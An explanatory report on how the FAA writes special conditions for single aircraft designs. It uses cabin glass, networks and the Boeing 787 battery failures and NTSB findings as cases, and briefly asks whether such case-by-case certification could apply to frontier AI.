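# Case-by-case rules for new technologies: how regulators set them, and whether they can suit frontier AI

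## How a regulator writes a rule for one product

Safety regulators mostly use general rules, which apply to everyone in a category, such as the US standards for large airplanes. Regulators write these rules with the technology of their day in mind, so eventually a manufacturer proposes a design that the rules do not cover. The regulator can then hold the product back until it has revised the general rule, or it can write something for that product alone. A rule, exemption or agreement for one product, one applicant or a narrow class is called a bespoke instrument.

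The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has written rules for single products for more than half a century. Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles have their own tools for this, and the state of Utah has signed agreements with individual AI companies. One proposal would certify frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, roughly as regulators certify aircraft. The FAA's procedure is a good example of the steps because the agency publishes both the law and its instructions to staff.

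In December 2019, Gulfstream applied to add two business jets, the G700 and G800, to an existing approval. Their cabins could contain large pieces of glass, such as partitions, floor panels or mirrored bulkheads. The federal rule on glass in large airplanes covered only windshields and windows, because designers had avoided using glass elsewhere, as it is heavy and breaks into sharp fragments that can kill. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the two jets therefore set four requirements for glass items of 4 kg or more. The glass must break into small pieces with fairly dull edges, and the installation must hold on to the fragments. The glass must withstand flight and landing loads, and also a passenger stumbling into it. It must stay in its mounting during an emergency landing. The maintenance instructions must keep the fixings reliable.

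### Type certification and the certification basis

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. *Type Certification* (2023), an FAA order for agency staff, splits a project into five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation (tests and inspections) and follow-up after approval. During requirements definition, the FAA sets the certification basis, the full list of requirements that this one design must meet, and the applicant agrees to it.

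According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for the Textron Model 700, a twelve-passenger, twin-engine executive jet, the airplane's certification basis included the standards for large airplanes, with specified amendments; the federal standards on fuel venting, exhaust emissions and noise; and special conditions.

The application date determines which version of the airworthiness standards applies. Once the FAA and the applicant agree on the certification basis, the FAA imposes new policy on the project only if it needs the policy to address an unsafe feature that it has already made other projects change. This keeps the requirements stable during a design effort that can take years, but it also means that a new airplane can enter service under standards that the FAA has since improved.

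Staff can adjust the standard list for one project by adding a special condition, accepting an equivalent-safety finding or granting an exemption. Special conditions address new technology most directly because they fill gaps in the code. For an aircraft that fits no existing category, such as an airship or an electric air taxi, the FAA can assemble a whole set of criteria.

### The legal test for a special condition

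The FAA's authority to write a rule for one product comes from its *Special conditions* (1967), section 21.16 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), which covers aviation. The FAA amended the section in 1980. The agency must first find that its regulations lack "adequate or appropriate safety standards" for a product because of a novel or unusual design feature. It must then prescribe the standards it finds necessary for "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations".

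The FAA treats a design feature as "novel" if the drafters of the applicable standards did not foresee its technology, even if the feature is familiar throughout the industry. Airliners have flown with side-stick controllers since the 1980s, but the FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), a catalogue of recurring certification questions, still lists special conditions as a requirement for any large airplane with a side-stick. The general rule on pilot forces does not fit a control that the pilot moves with the wrist.

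The product must meet a level of safety equivalent to what the existing standards would require of a conventional one. When FAA staff submit a proposed special condition for approval, they must describe the novel feature, explain how the existing standard falls short, and include an evaluation that the proposal "neither raises nor lowers the standard" in the regulations. Staff may not use a special condition to tighten old standards when the design contains nothing novel. This gives manufacturers some protection against a regulator who would like to use each new application to ask for more.

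This test requires something to compare the new product with. For cabin glass the comparison was easy. The FAA said that an airplane with large glass features should be as safe as one with traditional, lightweight materials. The comparison gets harder the less a product resembles anything the code already covers. An AI model that can do many unrelated tasks has no obvious conventional counterpart, so a regulator who used this test for frontier AI would have to choose a baseline before writing any requirement.

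### Issue papers and means of compliance

Drafting starts with an issue paper, a working document in which the FAA and the applicant record their positions on an unsettled point. According to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the agency adopted this format because staff used to handle such points in conversation and by letter, and many went unrecognised until late in a project.

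A paper has up to four stages. At stage 1, FAA staff state the issue and give the background. They add the FAA's position at stage 2 and the applicant's position, usually in the applicant's own words, at stage 3. Stage 4 contains the conclusion. Most papers start at stage 2, with the FAA's position already included. The FAA instructs its staff to give directions that will enable the applicant to comply "without dictating design".

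The most common type of issue paper covers a means of compliance, which is the set of tests, analyses or standards an applicant uses to show that a design meets a requirement. The FAA includes a sample about engine mounts. An existing rule requires the mounts to be fireproof, and the regulations define fireproof as equivalent to steel. The fictional manufacturer has used titanium, which may not carry loads as well as steel when hot. In the sample, the FAA requires the manufacturer to hold the loaded structure in a flame of 2,000 degrees, give or take 50, for fifteen minutes. Unless the manufacturer can work out the expected loads more exactly, the structure must carry the limit flight loads for at least the first five minutes. After that, the engineers may assume that the engine has stopped and switch to a different set of loads.

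In that example, the requirement already existed, and the two sides only had to agree on how to show that titanium meets it. A special condition is for cases where the requirement is missing, and staff may not use one to prescribe tests for a rule that already covers the feature. Some projects need both a special condition and an agreed way to show compliance. For a large airplane with a composite fuselage, the FAA requires special conditions on how well occupants would survive a crash, plus an issue paper on the means of complying with them.

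When an issue paper addresses a missing requirement, its wording becomes the basis for the text that the FAA later publishes. Drafters can borrow existing text, for example by taking a provision for a small airplane from the large-airplane standards, and applicants may propose text similar to special conditions that the FAA recently issued for the same feature on another model. The FAA issues a special condition even when the applicant promises to comply voluntarily, so that the certification basis remains an exact record of the rules for the product.

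The FAA has more power than the applicant in this exchange. If they cannot agree, the FAA may write the conclusion itself, and an applicant who does not comply with it gets no approval. Congress somewhat strengthened applicants' position with a 2020 statute that required the agency to set up a process for resolving such issues on agreed milestones, with a right of appeal for certain parties. The FAA's *Order 8100.20* implements that process.

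Outsiders see little of the negotiation while it is going on. The FAA treats an open issue paper as internal deliberation and exempts it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act as far as the law allows. It may release a closed paper, but only after consulting the applicant and removing proprietary information to the applicant's satisfaction. The FAA has a decent reason to restrict access, since the papers contain design details that competitors would want to see. But the public comments only after the regulator and the company have settled on a text, usually without seeing the arguments that produced it.

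### Notice, comment and the two exceptions

The FAA's Policy and Standards Division must agree that a special condition is necessary before a rulemaking project can begin. The certification branch, which deals with the applicant, then drafts the text and coordinates it with them. The division reviews the draft and turns it into a notice, and the agency's lawyers clear the notice for the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and official notices. After the comment period, the division and the branch work through the comments, write the final special condition, and publish it in the Federal Register. The branch sends the applicant a signed copy.

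This is a version of notice and comment, the standard US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and answers them in the final text. Under the FAA's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000), part 11 of 14 CFR, anyone may comment. Comments must be in English, identify the docket (the public file for that rule), and include the commenter's name and address. Requests for more time must be made at least ten days before the deadline, and any extension the agency grants applies to everyone.

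Special conditions have their own provision, section 11.38, and it repays a close reading. It opens with a concession: the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute on how agencies make rules, does not require notice and comment for "rules of particular applicability". A special condition for one airplane model is such a rule. The FAA nevertheless commits itself to publishing proposed special conditions for comment, and then reserves two circumstances in which it may skip the step:

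- Paragraph (a) covers delay. The FAA considers prior notice "impracticable" if there would be a significant delay in delivery of the affected aircraft, and it considers such a delay contrary to the public interest.
- Paragraph (b) covers repetition. The FAA considers prior notice "unnecessary" if the public has already had opportunities to comment on "substantially identical proposed special conditions" and the agency is satisfied that new comments are unlikely.

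Either ground is enough on its own, and in both cases the FAA must invite comment when it publishes the final special condition. Paragraph (a) is slightly misdrafted. Read literally, it refers to delay caused by issuing the design approval, but the FAA applies it to delay that the comment procedure would cause, which is clearly what the drafters meant.

The Federal Register for March 17, 2017 contains an example of each route, a page apart. Boeing's 787-10, a stretched version of the 787, had a system that moves the elevators automatically to damp a slow oscillation of the wings and body. According to the FAA, no manufacturer had previously used an active system of this kind to satisfy the rule on flutter, the self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy an airframe. The agency published a proposal first, and the final conditions took effect a month after they were published. It also told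 future applicants that it was not prepared to accept a system that suppresses an oscillation that would otherwise grow.

The neighbouring notice concerns the Textron Model 700 airplane, whose electronic networks allowed access from inside the cabin, for instance through wireless devices, to systems that earlier designs had kept isolated. The FAA skipped prior comment because waiting would significantly delay the design approval "and thus delivery" of the airplane, and because the substance of the conditions had already been through public comment several times without drawing substantive comments. The conditions bound Textron from the day of publication, and the public then had 45 days, until May 1, to comment. The agency stated that it might change the conditions in response. It also noted that the action was "not a rule of general applicability", which is what the statutory exemption from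 notice and comment depends on.

The final text for the Textron has two provisions. The design must isolate or protect the airplane's electronic systems from unauthorised access inside the airplane, and must prevent inadvertent or malicious changes to anything that safe flight requires. Textron must also establish procedures that let the operator keep those safeguards working after later modifications. Neither provision specifies a test method. The cabin-glass conditions are more specific, and require the applicant to show safe breakage by impact and puncture tests and by testing to failure. A regulator can write a rule for one product at either level of detail, but with broader wording, more of the actual standard is set in the means of compliance, which the public sees much less of.

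The FAA issued its 2024 Gulfstream notice without prior public comment, solely because the conditions repeated earlier ones. That reason seemed sound. In 2017 the FAA had issued conditions for glass in an earlier airplane, in almost the same words and under headings such as strength and retention, and by 2024 it reported that several rounds of public comment had produced no substantive response. The record does not show whether this was because the text was good or because few people outside the industry had the knowledge or motive to respond.

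Delay is the weaker reason for skipping outside scrutiny. Almost any manufacturer can cite a delivery schedule by the end of a long project, and paragraph (a) does not limit this ground to conditions that the public has seen before. A wholly new requirement could take effect without scrutiny because a customer was waiting. In the Textron case the repetition ground also applied, so the delay ground mattered little.

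The time from application to published condition was a little over two years for the Textron, more than three and a half for the 787-10 and about four for the Gulfstream jets. These gaps are a poor measure of how fast the FAA can write a rule, since they include time when the manufacturers were still designing the aircraft. The timing depends on the certification project, and the agency can draft the conditions while that project is under way.

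After publication, the special condition becomes part of the certification basis, and the applicant must show compliance with it as with any other requirement. It also applies to later models on the same type certificate that have the same feature. If testing turns up something new, the FAA can amend the condition or add another by repeating the original procedure.

### How the special condition differs from its neighbours

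The other instruments are easy to confuse with the special condition, partly because the phrase "equivalent level of safety" appears in more than one of them.

| Instrument | Who asks | What changes | Who may comment | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special condition | FAA staff, who identify a gap in the standards | One design gets an added requirement | Anyone, normally before it takes effect and otherwise afterwards | As part of that design's certification basis, unless the FAA amends it |
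| Exemption | The applicant, by petition | The applicant no longer has to meet a stated rule, in whole or part | Anyone, usually for 20 days; the FAA may skip this for good cause | As long as the grant allows; the FAA can set an end date |
| Equivalent-safety finding | The applicant, during the project | The rule stays, and the FAA accepts another way of reaching its level of safety | Nobody, though the FAA publishes a memorandum | As part of that design's certification basis |
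| General rule | The FAA, or anyone by petition | The code changes for the whole category | Anyone, normally before it takes effect | Until the FAA amends or repeals it |

An equivalent-safety finding is for a design that does not meet the letter of a rule but has features that make up for it. For example, the large-airplane standards call for a non-stabilised magnetic compass, and the FAA says an applicant needs a finding to install an electronic standby instrument with a remote magnetic sensor instead. The agency explains its reasoning in a public memorandum but does not take comments on it.

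A petition to the FAA for an exemption from a rule must explain why the exemption would benefit the public as a whole. It must also explain either why the exemption would not harm safety or how it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. The FAA asks for the petition 120 days before the petitioner needs the exemption. When deciding whether to skip public comment, the agency considers whether granting the petition would set a precedent, whether it has granted an identical exemption before, whether delay would hurt the petitioner and whether the petition arrived on time. If the FAA denies the petition, the petitioner has 60 days to ask for reconsideration.

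If a petition for exemption makes a good case that the design is as safe as the rule would make it, the FAA may make an equivalent-safety finding instead, because findings are generally quicker. Speed is a fair reason, but the switch also removes public comment. Exemptions are still useful when the FAA needs time to work out a standard test method. It may grant one with an end date in the meantime, and it gives the dynamic testing of side-facing seats as an example.

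A special condition can also be a step toward a general rule. In the 1980s manufacturers of small airplanes began to use composite materials for primary structure, which the FAA handled through special conditions. In 1993 it added suitable standards to the small-airplane code, and special conditions were no longer appropriate for that purpose. Similarly, applicants can now comply with a new section of the code, 25.302, instead of special conditions on how a large airplane's automatic flight controls interact with its structure. But the change can be slow. As of March 2026 the FAA still required special conditions on crash survival for every large airplane with a composite fuselage, and pointed applicants to the conditions on earlier models as a template.

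## The lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed in two Boeing 787 airliners nine days apart, and aviation authorities grounded all 787s. One battery burned while the airplane stood at a gate in Boston, and the other failed in flight over Japan. More than five years earlier, after taking public comment, the FAA had written a special condition for these batteries that prohibited almost exactly what happened.

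The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent nearly two years working out how the battery had been approved. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) is a letter to the FAA from May 2014, and its *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) is the final report on the Boston incident, from that November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
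| March 2003 | Boeing applies for a type certificate for the 787-8 |
| September 2004 | Boeing tells the FAA that it intends to use lithium-ion batteries |
| March 2006 | The FAA describes the problem in an issue paper |
| November 2006 | The battery maker drives a nail through one cell to see whether its neighbours fail |
| January 2007 | The FAA approves Boeing's plan of tests and analyses |
| April 30, 2007 | The FAA publishes the proposed special condition |
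| June 14, 2007 | The comment period ends |
| October 11, 2007 | The FAA publishes the final text, which takes effect on November 13 |
| August 26, 2011 | The FAA approves the airplane |
| January 2013 | Two batteries fail, and the FAA grounds the US fleet |
| April 2013 | The FAA approves a redesigned battery system |

### Why the old battery rules did not fit

Boeing wanted to use lithium-ion cells in the 787's main battery, which powers selected electronics on the ground and in flight. It wanted an identical battery to start the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. It also planned lithium-ion batteries for the flight-control electronics, the emergency lights and the flight recorders' independent power supply. No large airliner had previously used permanently installed lithium-ion cells for its main and APU batteries.

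The FAA's battery rules dated from 1965, when the agency reworded older requirements. It added to them in 1977 and 1978, after nickel-cadmium batteries had led to more fires and failures in small airplanes. So the FAA had already adapted these rules to a new battery chemistry once, but only after fires.

In its final notice on the 787, the FAA gave three reasons why its existing rules were inadequate for lithium-ion batteries, drawing on problems in other industries, from mobile phones to electric vehicles. First, overcharging a lithium-ion cell heats it and deposits unstable metallic lithium inside it, which can ignite. This can lead to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure, which is worse in large batteries because they contain more electrolyte. Second, discharging some types of cell too far, typically below 2.4 volts, corrodes the electrodes and permanently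 reduces capacity, a loss that pilots' simple voltage check may not reveal. Third, some lithium-ion cells contain a flammable liquid electrolyte, unlike lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries, so a breached battery can fuel a fire.

In its explanation, the FAA mentioned that lithium-ion cells were more susceptible to internal failures, but then turned to overcharging. It did not discuss a cell that short-circuits internally without a fault in the charging system.

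The special condition, numbered 25-359-SC, replaced four paragraphs of the old rule for the 787's lithium-ion batteries. It has nine numbered conditions:

1. Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during any failure of the charging or monitoring system that the applicant has not shown to be "extremely remote". Such failures must not cause an explosion.
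2. The design must "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".
3. Explosive or toxic gases must not accumulate in hazardous quantities, either in normal operation or after a failure not shown to be extremely remote.
4. The installation must meet the existing fire-protection rule for flammable fluids, which the FAA had not previously applied to batteries in large airplanes.
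5. Escaping corrosive fluids or gases must not damage nearby structure, equipment or wiring badly enough to cause a major failure.
6. The installation must prevent hazardous effects on structure or essential systems from the most heat that a short circuit of the battery, or of a single cell, can generate.
7. The charging rate must be under automatic control, and a warning system must disconnect the charger if the battery overheats or fails.
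8. If safe flight depends on a battery, the crew must get a warning when its charge is too low for departure.
9. Maintenance instructions must cover regular capacity checks and the storage of spare batteries.

In aircraft certification, "extremely remote" means less than one occurrence in 10 million flight hours. An applicant could therefore avoid parts of conditions 1 and 3 by showing that a failure was that rare. Condition 2 has no such exception. Read literally, it prohibits thermal runaway however unlikely, a standard that perhaps no lithium-ion battery of the time could have met. The FAA and Boeing would have to agree on what it meant in practice.

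### One commenter, four points, no changes

The FAA published its proposal on April 30, 2007, and gave the public 45 days to comment. Commenters had to send two copies by mail or delivery. The agency said the most helpful comments would refer to a specific part of the text, explain any recommended change and include supporting data.

The only comment came from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, which supported the proposal provided that the FAA fully addressed the concerns about lithium-ion batteries. ALPA attached a September 2006 FAA report on the flammability of lithium-ion cells packed in bulk, and raised points on four of the nine conditions. The FAA answered each point and issued the text as proposed.

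ALPA asked for a stronger condition 3 that would require the design to keep explosive or toxic gases out of the cabin, and for crew procedures and training in case gases got in anyway. The FAA replied that an existing rule already kept hazardous quantities of smoke in cargo compartments from reaching people, that condition 3 applied everywhere in the airplane, and that crews would not need extra training. Of the FAA's answers, this one looks worst now, because the APU battery was in an electronics bay, where the rule about cargo compartments did not apply. In Boston, after the passengers had left, smoke from that bay entered the aft cabin, where one witness described it as "intense" and another as "caustic smelling". Boeing's later redesign sends battery gases out of the airplane through a duct, which is roughly what ALPA had wanted.

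ALPA's original comment asked the FAA to require a means for the crew to put out a battery fire. In ALPA's reading, the flammable-fluids rule treated this only as an option. The comment cited the FAA's own report that a fairly small fire could make a cell vent electrolyte that ignites easily. On August 10, well after the deadline, ALPA clarified by e-mail that its main concern was prevention. It wanted the FAA to make clear that a fire from these batteries was unacceptable in any situation, and it objected to any use of an "equivalent level of safety" to get around that. The FAA replied that it shared the concern and that its requirements were "intended to prevent lithium battery fires", but it did not explain how it would check that Boeing had met that goal.

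ALPA's request for extinguishers would probably not have helped much, though. People can enter the aft electronics bay only from the ground, so the crew could not have fought a fire there in flight. In Boston, a mechanic used a dry-chemical extinguisher, but the flames continued. Since the redesign, Boeing's procedures have been for firefighters to let a failing battery vent and to stand by. The union was right to emphasize prevention, but condition 2 already prohibited runaway, so ALPA would have had to ask which test would prove that the battery met the condition.

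In its comment on condition 7, ALPA raised the case of the automatic disconnect failing while the battery was charging. The FAA agreed and said that condition 7 already covered this case. It does not fully cover it, because it requires a disconnect but has no provision for the disconnect failing. Condition 1, on failures of the charging system, comes closer. A small edit would have fixed this, but the omission did not cause the events of 2013, because the NTSB concluded that overcharging had not caused the Boston failure.

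ALPA also wanted condition 8 to specify where the low-charge warning would appear, who would see it and what training crews would get. The FAA said it would deal with these questions when it evaluated the flight deck. This was reasonable, and a better low-charge warning would have made no difference in Boston, where the airplane had shown no abnormal battery indication since its delivery. However, the FAA's answer moved the decision to a stage of the project that the public does not see.

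Nobody in the consultation asked whether one failed cell could cause the next to fail. Answering that required laboratory knowledge of large lithium-ion batteries, and some of the people who had it worked on cars.

### How Boeing showed compliance

Boeing hired Thales, a French company, to design the power-conversion system, and Thales subcontracted the battery to GS Yuasa of Kyoto. The two companies carried out the analyses and qualification tests. Boeing reviewed their work and prepared the documents that the FAA used to decide whether the airplane complied.

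In the FAA's issue paper of March 2006, Boeing stated that its planned certification tests would show that the design ruled out internal short circuits. But the plan that the FAA approved in January 2007 did not include a test that induced an internal short circuit to find its worst effects. According to the NTSB, Boeing left this test out based on one experiment and the service record of a similar cell.

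In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through the case of one cell in a fully charged eight-cell battery, which short-circuited the cell. The cell heated up and vented smoke, and the cells next to it got warmer but did not vent. Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would at worst produce some smoke, which the ventilation system could handle, and that the failure would not spread, damage the battery case or start a fire.

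The experiment was a development test that the FAA had not required, and the NTSB found several reasons to doubt that it settled the question. The battery was a preproduction unit that differed from the final design. Its metal case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the airplane. GS Yuasa ran the test at the temperature of the electronics bay on a typical flight, around 10 to 15°C, although the battery's permitted maximum was 70°C. The safety assessment also relied on a single trial. The companies later mentioned other nail tests but had no records for the investigators to review.

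Boeing's safety assessment, dated September 2009, used the result in a standard analysis that sorts failures by severity and assigns each a maximum probability. Venting with fire was "catastrophic", so it had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Venting or smoke without fire was "hazardous", with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing decided that only overcharging could cause a fire, and made its protections against overcharging the strictest. It listed internal short circuits among the causes of venting without fire.

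Boeing also had to estimate how often cells would vent. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar industrial cells in service, none of which had failed, and used statistical methods to derive a failure rate from that record. Boeing's estimate was about one venting in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB accepted that this method was normal for components that work under similar stresses, but found no documented comparison of the industrial cells' working conditions with those on an airplane. For example, an airliner's battery goes through repeated changes of altitude, unlike the industrial cells.

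This reasoning depended on a narrow reading of condition 2. At an NTSB hearing in April 2013, Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had considered the condition relevant only to failures that led to venting with smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. But the condition prohibits self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure, without mentioning fire, and Boeing itself treated the nail test as a case of thermal runaway in one cell. The test was therefore evidence of a problem under the literal wording, though the FAA and Boeing took it as evidence of compliance under their shared reading.

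The formal qualification tests did not show whether thermal runaway would spread from one cell to others. GS Yuasa short-circuited the battery externally, overcharged it at 36 volts for 25 hours, discharged it to zero, and stored it at 85°C for 18 hours. The NTSB considered these tests insufficient on this question because none of them had pushed a cell into runaway.

Two battery failures during development were also warnings. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the company that made the charger. Investigators did not establish the cause, but they suspected an internal short circuit followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009, a battery vented electrolyte at a test facility, most likely because repeated over-discharging and fast recharging had created an internal short circuit in one cell. The FAA knew about both events. After each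 one, GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery with Boeing's approval, mostly changing how charging was controlled. A Boeing representative later cited the 2009 failure in support of the company's assumption, because it had not spread from the first cell. The NTSB disagreed because the test was not designed to examine spreading.

The FAA approved the test plan almost four months before it published the proposed conditions. Boeing could still have revised the plan with the FAA's agreement, so a good comment in June 2007 might have had some effect. But the proposal did not include the plan, and a member of the public who read condition 2 would have had no reason to suspect that the FAA was interpreting it so narrowly.

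### The failures of January 2013

On the morning of January 7, a 787 that Japan Airlines had owned for 18 days arrived in Boston. It had flown 169 hours. At about 10:21, after the passengers and crew had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the aft cabin. The APU, then the airplane's only source of power, shut down. A mechanic opened the electronics bay and found heavy smoke and two flames, about three inches long, at the front of the battery case. Firefighters removed the battery about 80 minutes after the first call. It took that long partly because the knob for disconnecting the battery had melted. One firefighter was slightly burned. All eight battery cells had gone into thermal runaway.

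On January 16, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that prohibited operators from flying the 787 until they had modified the battery system or taken other action that the agency approved. The order affected only one US airline, with six airplanes, but authorities in Japan and other countries also grounded the 787.

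The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate of one venting in 10 million hours had been right, the chance of at least one by then would have been about half a percent. There had been two, or about one per 26,000 hours, which is nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to measure the rate precisely, but the estimate was clearly far too low.

### What the investigators found

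The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit in one of two neighbouring cells had led to thermal runaway, which then spread. The heat had destroyed too much evidence for investigators to tell what caused the short circuit. At GS Yuasa's factory, they saw workers flatten the cell windings by hand, which could leave wrinkles, and saw welding close to open cells, which could introduce metal particles. The factory's scans were too coarse to show small defects.

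France's accident investigation bureau, which Thales advised, objected to the emphasis on manufacturing. It pointed out that investigators had found no foreign particles in the failed battery and had not proved that wrinkles led to lithium deposits. It asked the NTSB to state among its formal findings that the root cause was unknown. The NTSB acknowledged the uncertainty in its analysis but left it out of the findings.

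This dispute is not very important for the special condition, because an internal short circuit can develop slowly and without any sign, whatever causes it. The NTSB therefore argued that manufacturers must show in certification tests that the battery can cope with one.

In March 2014, the NTSB tested two complete batteries by driving a nail into one cell. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Takamatsu incident, did the same with three. Along with GS Yuasa's original experiment, that makes six tests:

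| Test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the bay in flight | No |
| NTSB, 2014 | Yes, by a single wire | 11 to 14°C | No, but the cell case fused to the battery case |
| NTSB, 2014 | No | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes, with the charger connected | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes, with the charger connected | 70°C | Yes |
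| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |

The failure spread when the battery was hot, and also at 30°C when the battery was connected much as it was on the airplane. GS Yuasa had tested a cool battery with no ground connection, which in hindsight was about the mildest combination of temperature and wiring.

The results also suggest that adding an internal short-circuit test to the plan might not have been enough. In the NTSB's own test of a grounded battery at a realistic temperature, the failure stayed in one cell, and a regulator who saw only that result could have approved the design. Results also depend on how the tester creates the short circuit. When the NTSB compared a nail, an indentation and a heated pad on single cells, peak temperatures at one point on the case ranged from about 240 to 375°C. Researchers had not agreed on a standard method. The NTSB therefore recommended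 tests that replicate the installation on the aircraft under the conditions that produce the worst outcome.

The FAA might still have noticed that no test addressed a runaway cell. The NTSB attributed its failure to do so partly to poor traceability, meaning the lack of a recorded link from each requirement to the evidence that satisfies it. No document that the FAA and Boeing had agreed on linked each special condition to the related hazards, the assumptions in the safety assessment, the battery's design requirements and the test data. A reviewer who saw condition 2 beside its evidence would probably have noticed that the case assumed failures do not spread. The available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA contain no discussion of that assumption either. The FAA's instructions to staff at the time did not call for this kind of tracing.

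Oversight of suppliers had similar gaps. The FAA did not audit GS Yuasa before the incidents because its Seattle office regarded the battery as a redundant system and so did not class it as critical. Boeing left the audits to Thales, whose two audits found none of the cell-manufacturing problems that the NTSB later observed.

The FAA could have learned about the hazard from battery researchers. As early as 2000, researchers on US Department of Energy programmes for car batteries had found that an internal short circuit could send a cell into thermal runaway, that the runaway could spread to other cells, and that several designs then vented smoke and fire. The NTSB found that the FAA had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to define the tests. The FAA also consulted members of an industry committee on lithium-ion batteries, but Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa all belonged to it, and the committee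 did not publish its standard until 2008, after the FAA had approved Boeing's plan.

The NTSB accepted that a regulator has to rely on manufacturers' knowledge, and that this had generally worked. Its case for outside experts was largely that their advice is most useful at the start. Manufacturers fix their designs early, but certification can take five years or more, and research in other industries continues in the meantime. New information is hard to use once the design is settled, and harder still once the airplane is in service.

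### The redesign and the recommendations

On March 12, 2013, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for recertifying the battery system, and on April 19 it approved the finished design. The new design has three layers of protection. To make a cell failure less likely, Boeing isolated each cell electrically, narrowed the voltage range and changed the manufacturing and acceptance tests. To stop a failure from spreading, it added insulation between the cells. In case those measures fail, the battery sits in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct that vents heat and gases outside the airplane.

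The NTSB noted that the enclosure went beyond what the special condition required. The FAA required the changes in another airworthiness directive, which took effect on April 26 and let the airplanes return to service. In practice, Boeing and the FAA no longer relied on the claim that runaway would not happen and instead designed for the possibility that it would. The certification tests on the new battery, as Boeing described them, were consistent with what the NTSB later recommended.

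The FAA and Boeing reviewed the airplane together and announced in March 2014 that it "was soundly designed" and had met its intended safety level. That November, the NTSB attributed the Boston incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit and to the FAA's failure to spot the deficiency. The joint review deserves less weight than the NTSB's independent one because the FAA and Boeing were reviewing their own work, although their review covered the whole airplane and the NTSB concentrated on the battery.

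In May 2014 the NTSB had sent the FAA five recommendations. Three were to develop a realistic runaway test, require it for new designs, and find reliable ways to trigger a runaway. Another was to recheck lithium-ion batteries already in service. Several other models, including the Airbus A380 and versions of the Boeing 777 and 737, had to meet the same special conditions as the 787, but each manufacturer had agreed with the FAA on its own methods of compliance. The shared conditions therefore did not guarantee that manufacturers had tested their batteries in the same way.

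In its November report, the NTSB added recommendations on the approval process. It asked the FAA to write guidance on tracing each special condition to its evidence, and to require applicants to discuss their key safety assumptions at certification planning meetings. It also asked Boeing to make sure that the conclusions in its safety assessments of new technology were valid.

The fifth of the May recommendations, A-14-036, bears most directly on how regulators write rules for single products. It asked the FAA to set up a panel of independent technical experts, when practicable and as early as possible in a certification project, to advise on methods of compliance for new technology. The FAA replied in August 2014 that it was arranging internal meetings on how to implement this. In November the NTSB judged this response acceptable and left the recommendation open.

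The closest later development is the Technical Advisory Board, a group of experts from inside and outside the FAA. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency expanded its use of these boards in February 2022 to meet, and in its view exceed, the requirements of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA does not connect the boards with the NTSB's recommendation in that document. It encourages project teams to form a board early, and it used one when it recertified the Boeing 737 MAX.

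A board's tasks can include identifying new technology whose failure could be catastrophic, which would presumably have covered the 787's batteries. The NTSB had wanted experts from outside both the FAA and the manufacturer, but board members may work for the FAA as long as they are independent of the project. Boards can also check whether similar systems have caused problems on other aircraft. In 2006 that check would have found little about large lithium-ion batteries, because the relevant failures had happened in phones, computers and car-battery laboratories.

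## Aircraft cybersecurity: from repeated special conditions to a general rule

The FAA also wrote special conditions for the 787's computer networks, because its standards did not cover electronic intrusion. It has done the same for every new large-airplane project since then, and for relevant changes to older designs. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule that would make most of these conditions unnecessary. As of mid-September 2026 it had apparently not adopted the rule, and it was still issuing the conditions.

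### What the conditions require

The proposal is the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). In it the agency listed three things that the conditions have generally required of an applicant:

1. Show that the design isolates the airplane's systems from unauthorised access, or protects them against it, whether the access comes from inside or outside the airplane.
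2. Show that the design prevents inadvertent changes, malicious changes and all adverse impacts to the equipment, systems and networks that safe operation requires.
3. Establish procedures to keep these protections working.

In a recent example, the avionics maker Honeywell applied in March 2025 for a supplemental type certificate, an approval to modify an existing design. Honeywell wanted to install a digital system in the Boeing 757-200 that would connect previously isolated electronics to airline networks, wireless devices, satellite links and the internet. The FAA issued its special conditions on June 1, 2026, without first seeking public comment, because earlier rounds had drawn no substantive comments. Honeywell must protect the electronics from "access by unauthorized sources external to the airplane", including access that maintenance work makes possible. It must also identify and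 assess the threats, put effective protections in place, and give operators procedures for keeping the airplane safe to fly after later modifications.

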